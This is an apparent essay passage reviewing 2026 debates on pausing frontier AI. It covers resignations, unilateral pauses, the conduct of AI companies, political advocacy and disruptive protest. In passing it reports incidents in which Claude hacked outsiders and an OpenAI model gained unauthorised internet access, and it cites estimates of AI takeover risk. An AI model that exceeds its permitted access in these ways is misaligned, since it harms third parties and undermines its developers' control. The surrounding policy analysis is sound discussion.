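Suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of a global pause by *x* and lowers the chance of surviving under Plan C by *y*. The overall chance of survival then changes by

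*x*(*a* − *c*) − (1 − *g* − *x*)*y*.

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In every row, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if a global pause happens, and the resignations make a pause one percentage point more likely.

| Assumptions | Chance of a global pause before | Survival under Plan C before | Effect on survival under Plan C | Change in overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
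| Resignations weaken a decent fallback | 10% | 40% | −1 point | −0.49 points |
| The fallback was poor anyway | 10% | 10% | −0.25 points | +0.48 points |
| A global pause was already fairly likely | 50% | 40% | −1 point | −0.09 points |
| Resignations leave the fallback unharmed | 10% | 40% | none | +0.40 points |

The top row is close to Alexander's picture. The resignations make a pause more likely but weaken a fallback that humanity will probably need. In the second row they weaken the fallback by the same proportion, a fortieth, but so few people expected it to work that the loss hardly matters. This is why urging everyone to quit makes sense with Yudkowsky's p(doom) but not with Alexander's. The bottom row is a cautious version of Mowshowitz's view, since he expects Plan C to gain a little.

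Under the top row's assumptions, resignations do more good than harm only if they take less than about 0.45 points from Plan C for each point they add to the chance of a pause. One person's departure would change both probabilities by a tiny fraction of a point, but whether leaving helps depends only on the ratio between the two effects.

The ratio also depends on the job. An alignment researcher's departure probably weakens Plan C more than a pretraining engineer's, which might even strengthen it if racing uses up time that safety research needs. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still reach different decisions.

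Many people would refuse to decide this way. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in endangering everyone will leave even if weighing the consequences favors staying, much as most people would refuse to help with a robbery that was going to happen anyway. Mowshowitz thinks building superintelligence now looks evil by the standards of that kind of ethics, though he does not subscribe to it in general.

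### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

The table also treats a company's choice as all or nothing. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander made the same mistake. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted as much deep in his post. Irving's preferred version goes roughly like this:

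1. A leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research. It can stop only its largest training runs, or its smaller capability experiments as well.
2. It defines the pause on its own terms, around its existing teams and projects, so that other work suffers less disruption. It also says that it would like to strengthen the definition over time with other companies and countries.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
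4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

A company that does this keeps its researchers, its income and its ability to go back to Plan C. It mainly risks losing part of its lead while it waits. With a four-week pause, a company six months ahead would give up a modest part of its lead for a chance at something larger, while a company three weeks ahead would risk its entire lead.

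Some pause advocates would rather have companies promise to stop once others do. Irving disputes that such a promise must be easier to obtain than an outright pause. A company that makes it must commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond. If a rival releases nothing for three months, it may have paused, or its latest training run may have failed. Irving says companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that stops first does not have to make this judgement, because it knows whether its own training runs have stopped.

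But the ambiguity returns at the end of Irving's plan, when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed its lead. By then the company is falling further behind its competitors every week, so it has a strong motive to conclude that nobody has. That motive would have less influence if the company set a date and a test in advance, ideally with an outside body applying the test.

Prominent campaigners have mostly asked for coordinated action too. Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* collected their statements to make this point. Yudkowsky wrote in his book that the goal is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt together, not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, described a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States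 and China do, and then the rest of the world. Neither man fits Alexander's later description of people with no plan for a race that continues.

Whether a worldwide pause could hold depends partly on engineering. A working group led by two Berkeley academics, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, studied a situation in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they could trust others to do the same or could catch cheats in reasonable time. In *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026), who had been sceptical of a pause, summarised the group's finding that one lasting at least a decade is feasible. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. Over time, governments would replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for such training, even if stolen.

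The group assumed that leaders would be willing to pause, so its finding is little evidence of how likely a global pause is. But it weakens one reason for dismissing the idea, that countries could never verify each other's compliance. Carlsmith's worry about algorithms remains, because the old chips would take time to phase out and better algorithms would make each one more powerful in the meantime.

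### If every side reasons the same way

The calculation also fails to account for rivals making similar calculations. Buterin bases his objection on this. He believes people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he traces to the Golden Rule, Kant and Alexander's own essays of the 2010s.

In those essays Alexander called violence a symmetric weapon because it works as well for bad people as for good ones, and reasoned debate an asymmetric one because, under good conditions, it favours whoever is right. Vitalik counts Plan C as symmetric because any company or country can decide that it is the responsible one and must get ahead of the others. He sees little practical difference between the thoughtful version of that idea and an openly nationalist one. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory all adopt Plan C, each speeds up because the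 others have, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work disappears.

Buterin says he has only medium confidence in this. He has admired Alexander since his teens, and he suspects that AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have shifted from thinking in terms of large coalitions to small ones.

Alexander replied that he had never wanted to skip the bargaining (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most convinced that alignment matters. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but wrote that if an attempt at a fair bargain fails, the next step should not be to press the better side to surrender unilaterally.

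He offered comparisons. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He hates war but would not tell good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, to avoid leaving it to bad people.

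Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, answered with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying, and a competitor builds an equally deadly one, promising to make it safe after everyone has joined.

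The two sets of comparisons differ over what happens when the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would be good for Ukraine, so the army is worth supplying. In Pace's social media example, the rival product kills people too, so it hardly matters who owns it. Which case AI resembles depends on the chance of surviving under Plan C, given in the table. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company would probably align its superintelligence, and Pace's fit if it would probably fail. The Mexican example adds the complaint that nobody gave the citizens the right to take over the country, which applies even if the plan succeeds. Coxon had made much the same complaint about private companies.

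Plan C also requires a lead, and Anthropic's may be small. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers the company's strategy from its behaviour. CA23, a pseudonymous author, thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, intends to use its lead at that point for alignment research, and will then let AI improve itself and gamble on one decisive intervention. CA23 sees merits in this strategy, including the policy influence that comes with commercial success and Anthropic's probable effect on its competitors' safety practices, but expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use.

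Even with AI systems doing much of the research, a month would be very little time for a problem that Hubinger says his company has no plan to solve. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic helped make the race this close by advancing the frontier and adding pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh also thinks it sped up Chinese companies through distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. If that is right, widening the lead and then using it may be harder than Plan C assumes.

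### Company conduct against company warnings

Plan C requires a lot from the companies as well as their employees. The leading companies would have to use their advantage for safety just when using it for anything else would be most profitable. Their behavior in 2026, when they had less to lose by slowing down, is some evidence of whether they would do so.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) complained in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models since the call. The writer added that company leaders had done "approximately zero things" resembling a slowdown since signing the 2023 statement on extinction, and advised readers to ignore whatever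 the companies say about risk.

That advice doesn't follow from the complaint. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Leaders can believe a warning and still act against it, and an alarming forecast can be true even if the person who made it behaves badly.

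In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the promise that most directly linked its warnings to its conduct. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which precautions its models require, the company had committed itself to slowing or stopping on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The third version dropped the unilateral commitment. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, put this on a list of nine complaints in October, and Amodei answered him at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the exchange:

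| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and has its model Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and predates the call to pace the frontier |
| It dropped the unilateral commitment, and added a weaker framework that does not bind its internal use of models | The company needs flexibility |
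| It played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, said "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted a bill that would override much state law | The company could have handled these better |

Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the previous year. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) highlights two of them, holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Amodei's list also included strict safeguards against biological misuse, support for California's AI law, and a dispute with the Pentagon. He calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He argues that the strategy works far better when the company is in the lead.

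The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it will give up speed, which Plan C eventually requires. Most of the items concern misuse, public policy or the choice of customers. Only the Mythos decision held back one of the company's own models, by delaying its release.

Some later steps go further. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier pretraining run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, and embedding outside evaluators in the company. These steps sacrifice speed and resemble parts of Irving's plan. Amodei has since written a second essay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, its proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz is frustrated that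 Amodei still asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Nate Soares of MIRI, writing on LessWrong as So8res (2026), holds the company to a more demanding standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, which is to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly make racing necessary.

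Soares thinks Amodei failed that test on television in September. When Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon and said the resignation wasn't primarily about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. By Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier he had put it at 25%. An executive who believes a race is forcing him to act as he does has good reason to alarm the people who could stop it, so a soft answer to a large audience counts against him more than another model release does.

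On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement, organised a new one that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that signatories objected to the company warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. One was from Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will kill everyone, so a signature is better evidence of disapproval of Anthropic's conduct than of fear of extinction.

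OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account, describes a broader halt from 20 September to 1 October, when the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed after removing live internet access from frontier training. A leading company can evidently stop for a short time, on its own terms, and keep its place among the leaders. But OpenAI paused in response to internal problems, regardless of what its rivals did, so the pauses did not test whether one company's restraint would lead other companies to follow.

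OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so give rivals a rough idea of its progress. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch", since companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI could not be sure anyone would reciprocate. A shared measure could reduce some of the ambiguity that Irving worries about, though prediction scores are only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. Zarkesh also concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure for competitive reasons.

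The case for staying also assumes that worried employees can speak up. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

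Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But colleagues who now keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs would be of little use to Plan C, which depends on people inside the companies insisting on stopping when it matters most.

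## Speaking plainly and campaigning for a halt

Campaigners for a halt want governments to stop the AI race by law and treaty, so that humanity's survival does not depend on whether a few companies' employees dare to speak up. They doubt that governments will act before voters and officials know about the danger. They therefore think that private research and careful papers are not enough, and that anyone who expects a catastrophe should say so publicly and organise lawfully to prevent it.

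For years, people in the field avoided speaking plainly about the risk. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* records the usual reasons, which were that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think anyone who raised it was crazy and stop listening. Elmore had heard this in effective altruism circles for about a decade. After a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, polls showed strong public support for regulating AI, and Elmore turned to campaigning.

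In *robo's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user robo (2024) was ruder about the old approach, writing that AI nerds had tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and that they thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban. robo also worried that if mass job losses convinced 40% of people that AI could take over, campaigners would have enormous support and almost no worked-out proposals for using it.

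### Soares's case for courage

In June 2025, less than three months before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Nate Soares urged people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. His essay, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so someone who mentions extinction as if it were shameful invites them to treat it that way. Soares thinks there is nothing to be embarrassed about, since Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers have all said the danger is real.

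Soares tells a story about a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI that improves itself could wipe out humanity and that the process might begin in as little as three years.

Soares uses "cowardice" to mean leaving out the content of the belief. He accepts that an arrogant tone can annoy people and cause a backlash. One person who replied to the essay agreed that shame is unhelpful but warned against calling a belief obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious.

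Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend helped draft it, and Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction explicitly and call for enforceable rules. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had required less.

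Soares concluded that politicians had never heard the real argument. Senator Ted Cruz was warning that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance was warning that it would entrench the large technology companies, but neither was talking about extinction. Soares added that a bill requesting annual paperwork looks fishy when it comes from people who think everyone may die, which is another form of the inconsistency charge.

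He admits that the veto fits both explanations. He offers the response to his book, which states the danger bluntly, as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people through friends of friends, including the economist Ben Bernanke, and most of them responded well. The friend conceded that the endorsements were changing their view of what Washington would tolerate, but pointed out that although courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

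This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable sample. Most famous people who received cold emails did not answer, and most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would yet do so in public, and their endorsements mattered most for passing a law.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that the book was an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Blunt statements from company insiders spread much more widely. Screenshots in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, show that within a week Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 170 million views and Evan Hubinger's reply had 42 million. Smith, an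 economics blogger, still thought that sceptics and China were not yet properly scared.

### Lawmakers who have not been told

Gabriel Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, the British nonprofit. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, breaks political change into four steps:

1. Attention. ControlAI reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails.
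2. Information. It tells them about superintelligence, the risk of extinction and what prevention would take.
3. Persuasion. They come to care.
4. Action. Each person does something that their position allows.

Alfour calls the third step the easiest, because lawmakers already want everyone, themselves included, to stay alive. He thinks most of them have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk. He says policy groups act as if persuasion were the hard part, and worry too much about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Experts warned ControlAI against raising extinction with lawmakers, and some advised it to stick to current issues. By February 2026, after little more than a year, it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign.

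Those 112 signed a short statement that cites the experts' warnings about extinction and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI but not for a halt.

A critic who commented on Alfour's post found only 35 members of the House of Commons on the list, about 5% of the chamber. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of five MPs the critic looked up at random, only Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. The others had talked about matters such as deepfakes and datacentres or had said nothing about AI. That same month, 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion about chatbots, so signatures of this kind may be easy to collect.

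Alfour answered that the House of Lords had also held two debates in January, one about extinction risk and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. His main point was that experts had been wrong to predict that lawmakers would refuse to listen. The signatures do show this, but they are weaker evidence that persuasion is easy, because an MP gives up very little by signing a statement. Another commenter thought that lawmakers would have to accept the whole underlying worldview to pass a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money.

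Alfour also argues on moral grounds that people who believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy are being dishonest if they do not make the belief abundantly clear, whatever the effect on their influence. He says those who have avoided the subject include government AI safety institutes and the organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. The critic replied that the speech by Lake, ControlAI's best convert, had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations Alfour was criticising.

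### Political will as the bottleneck

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, supports Alfour's diagnosis but expects persuasion to take much longer. Its author runs a think tank, the French organisation CeSIA, that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The essay sorts policymakers into levels:

| Level | What the policymaker does |
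|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem |
| 1 | Believes that AI poses an existential risk |
| 2 | Actively pushes for measures against it |
| 3 | Keeps pushing even alone or at some cost |

The author estimated that at least a third of the policymakers they had met at international forums had not reached level 0. In the United States, 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three had reached level 3. CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

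The essay argues that political will matters more than new ideas because many existing ideas go unused. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, still have no legal duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended this for years and the American government's own AI plan mentions it. The essay also cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the difference, but he still expects the risk to be lower under such an agreement.

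The author blames campaigners too. About ten civil society groups, most of which had endorsed a call for red lines on AI, sent an international consultation a joint document that named no specific risk. They hoped the document would help them gain access, and feared officials would dismiss all of it over one alarming item. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks before sending its own submission, which named the risks. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the author now regrets.

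The essay cites research on deep canvassing, in which volunteers hold long, personal conversations on people's doorsteps. Ten minutes of this shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour briefing for an official with twenty other priorities will probably do almost nothing by itself, so the author wants several independent people to repeat the message over months or years. If that is right, ControlAI's 150 briefings are a reasonable start, but lawmakers who had one meeting in 2025 need more.

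### Three researchers for each advocate

Industry talks to policymakers about AI far more than civil society or academics do. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meanwhile, most people who work on AI governance (laws and institutions for AI) do research.

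A series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to count the researchers and advocates working on American AI governance. Its author worked at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that most AI safety funders had refused to support. The author used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort people by job title. Policy analysts and fellows counted as researchers, and communications or government relations staff as advocates. Managers and support staff counted partly towards each group, depending on what their organisation did. The count left out government employees, most academics and everyone in technical alignment.

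It came to 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Some of the choices were debatable, but changing them makes little difference:

| Way of counting | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding the author's ten colleagues, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding 22 staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI, all as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
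| Assuming researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

The author made snap judgements about who belonged on the list and did not publish it, but offered to consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it. All the data came from public pages, so anyone could repeat the count. The errors would have to be very large to bring the ratio close to one.

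The series argues that the ratio should be reversed, because governance research helps only if someone takes it to people in power. It compares advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. A building firm with a thousand carpenters benefits from a surveyor, but one carpenter with five surveyors will build very few houses. The analogy fits papers that nobody in government reads, but it works less well for research that a treaty would need, such as ways to check that no country is secretly training a powerful model. Retraining researchers as advocates may also disappoint, since the series itself describes the best advocates as extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and researchers often aren't.

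People face a similar choice between slowing AI and aligning it. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, exchanged drafts privately until neither wanted to revise further, and by then each had convinced the other on many points. Alexander attacks SURA in *Against SURA*, but he also supports part of the campaigners' case. He says there that people were right to put more into a global pause after 2023, when ChatGPT got the public's attention, but that the shift has since gone too far.

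### Marches and walkouts

PauseAI began as little more than an online chat server and became the best-known group organising lawful protests for a pause. Its American branch, which Elmore runs, helped to establish protest as a tactic in a field whose members had mostly written for one another. Elmore personally calls for a global, indefinite pause. Early in 2026 the movement was preparing a conference, PauseCon US, apparently to reach politicians and their staff directly.

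Other people have started to demand a pause for different reasons. In London, demonstrators marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind. According to a photograph caption in Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, they were protesting the rapid growth of datacentres and AI's effects on society and the environment. They wanted development paused until the law provided safety measures and democratic control.

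The American walkout of 20 October 2026 drew on a similarly broad set of complaints. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders from civil rights groups and national labour unions founded it to express public anger about AI and win federal legislation. Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where the issue is most familiar. Taking part in these rallies was much less demanding than joining the year's hunger strikes and blockades.

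Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement, and AI-focused groups such as Stop the AI Race. The page accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. It also quotes Coxon, Hubinger and other insiders on the risk to everyone's lives. The walkout's model is the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982.

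An alliance like this gives people who fear extinction far more potential supporters than they could recruit alone, but less say over the result. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a law on datacentres' water use could satisfy the protester holding it without making superintelligence any safer.

Campaigning on nearer harms can also undermine the honesty that Soares and Alfour ask for. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called a past ControlAI campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading, but he listed it among the short campaigns that ControlAI had run to get funding before the group focused on extinction. Irreplaceable is less open to Habryka's complaint because its page states the extinction warning prominently beside the others.

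Some of Katja Grace's colleagues find the prospect of public involvement alarming in itself. Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers, says in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026) that they seem to imagine the public as a "wild and crazy god" that could do anything once awake. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.

### What campaigners could lose

People who speak plainly can lose credibility if the catastrophe doesn't happen when they said it might. A senator who is told now that AI may kill everyone by 2029 will be less willing to listen in 2030 if it hasn't. A successful pause could also hurt campaigners' credibility, because it would prevent the disaster that might have proved them right. *AI pause the case for ASAP* includes this fear among the reasons people give for pausing later, all of which it finds very questionable. These people expect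 that if AI seems harmless during a pause that damages the economy, the public may turn against safety work altogether. They also say that current models aren't dangerous yet, that more advanced ones would help with safety research during a pause, and that the world may tolerate a pause of only a few months.

Elmore's view that a 5% chance is reason enough for a pause answers part of the worry. A campaign built on a modest probability can stay credible after a decade without a catastrophe, just as a year without fires doesn't undermine the case for fire insurance. Soares's advice to say what you actually believe also leaves room for doubt, since someone who believes the chance is 10% will say 10%. Soares and Yudkowsky have less room themselves because they put "everyone dies" in the title of a book.

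Polarisation is a more immediate danger. Many of Irreplaceable's partners belong to the American left, and the two senators it quotes are Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Sanders had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Republicans could easily come to see a halt as their opponents' project, and a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The CeSIA essay replies that AI policy is already partisan, which is true, but it could become more partisan. The mix of people who praised the book, from Goldberg to Bannon, is a better reason for hope.

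Campaigners can lose access as well. Officials may stop inviting people who talk about extinction, and a company may stop sharing information with a group that organises marches to its offices. Public pressure could also lead companies to focus on looking responsible. The CeSIA essay accepts that discretion is sometimes sensible in a first meeting, if it can win a measure that people can support without believing in catastrophe. It also suggests that cautious organisations invite someone blunter. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside international AI summits, had policymakers listen to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that doom is 99.999% likely, and some left shaken.

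The Effective Altruism Forum series is less sympathetic to discretion. It argues that a group that passes for an ordinary national security think tank will be one of thousands in Washington, and no politician will have a reason to call it when an AI emergency comes. Access is worth protecting if a group has a particular use for it, but an organisation that never mentions its main concern for fear of losing its contacts gets little from them.

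### What a halt could cost

Grace also disagrees with her colleagues about the halt itself. They worry about over-regulation and about getting the rules exactly right, which she considers the sophisticated position. She thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also thinks badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, so she counts the harm they do as over-regulation too.

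This works if a bad law slows everyone, but a law that slowed only the most careful companies would make matters worse, and so might one that gave a government exclusive control of the technology. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* discusses two opponents, known online as janus and antra, who object that a pause would give more power to governments and committees. It replies that committees with a serious task can do good work, and that racing leaves companies little room for anything besides making AI more capable.

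*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* makes the sharper objection that campaigners assume slower development will be more careful but cannot say why. It allows one exception, Yudkowsky's proposal to wait until biotechnology has made humans more intelligent. Alexander's account of a global pause adds alignment research as another use of the time, so campaigners do have an answer, though they cannot guarantee that the research would succeed.

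A delay would also mean more deaths if AI could save lives. In *Stop!*, a plea to everyone building frontier AI, Geoff Ralston (2026) accepts that advanced AI will save lives but argues that specialised systems can do this. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also accepts some short-term economic pain and points out that the world has barely begun to use the AI it already has.

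Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly everything will find specialised systems a poor substitute. A little over 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, and we count only people living now, then by this rough calculation that person should accept each year of delay that lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points.

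Greenblatt's original estimates differ by 38 percentage points. If a takeover would kill everyone, cutting the risk by that much would justify a delay of about 50 years, even on assumptions chosen to weigh against delay. Someone who puts the whole risk at 2%, like the Effective Altruism Forum writer who recommended saving for a pension, could justify a delay of less than three years. Counting future generations would lengthen the acceptable delay, as long as development eventually resumed.

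Grace thinks it almost certainly would. She compares her opponents to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) expresses the fear she describes. It argues that AI progress currently depends on a huge wave of investment that would be hard to restart, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter in which the technology advanced only as computer chips gradually improved. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

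By that reasoning, AI would still become cheaper to develop every year, which suggests a long delay rather than a permanent one. But a treaty that also restricted chips would stop even that slow progress, and some campaigners would welcome a permanent halt. Elmore asks for an indefinite pause, and Alexander's description of a global pause includes steps to strengthen it so that it never has to end. To win support from people like wolajacy, a campaign would have to say what evidence of safety would allow development to resume.

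## Disruptive protest and the rejection of violence

Some people who want AI development halted expect lawful campaigning to take longer than humanity has. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, told reporters from KQED and other outlets in late 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, and asked the reporters what they would do. By then she was awaiting trial for helping to blockade OpenAI's headquarters.

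### The case for emergency conduct

Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that demands a permanent, worldwide ban on developing AI. Its members agree with the critics that anyone who believed in the danger would act drastically. Guido Reichstadter, one of its two founders, said that everyone who understands the threat has a responsibility to take direct nonviolent action immediately.

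Reichstadter also claimed a "right of necessity". In criminal law, necessity can excuse an offence committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm, if nothing lawful would have prevented it. The moral version of the argument likewise requires that the harm is imminent, that lawful methods are too slow, and that breaking the law helps.

Whether the harm is close depends on how fast AI develops. Kaufmyn's estimate sounded extreme in 2025, but the AI Futures Project now expects an AI able to match a laboratory's staff within the period she gave. More would still have to happen after that for humanity to go extinct.

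Supporters point to other movements to show that lawful methods are too slow. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that campaigners against a profitable industry give warnings, meet indifference, and eventually turn to sit-ins and blockades. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a site about protest movements, cites Extinction Rebellion, whose disruption of central London in 2019 pushed the British Parliament to speak of a "climate emergency". Parliament could adopt that phrase without closing any power stations, so the precedent is better evidence that disruption changes politicians' language than that it changes their actions.

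Stop AI has most trouble showing that its offences help to prevent the harm, as its best-known blockade illustrates.

### The blockade of OpenAI

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both had been involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore kicked them out for wanting to break the law. Reichstadter had already broken the law for another cause in 2022, when he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Temperament, as much as p(doom), may therefore separate him from worried researchers who don't protest.

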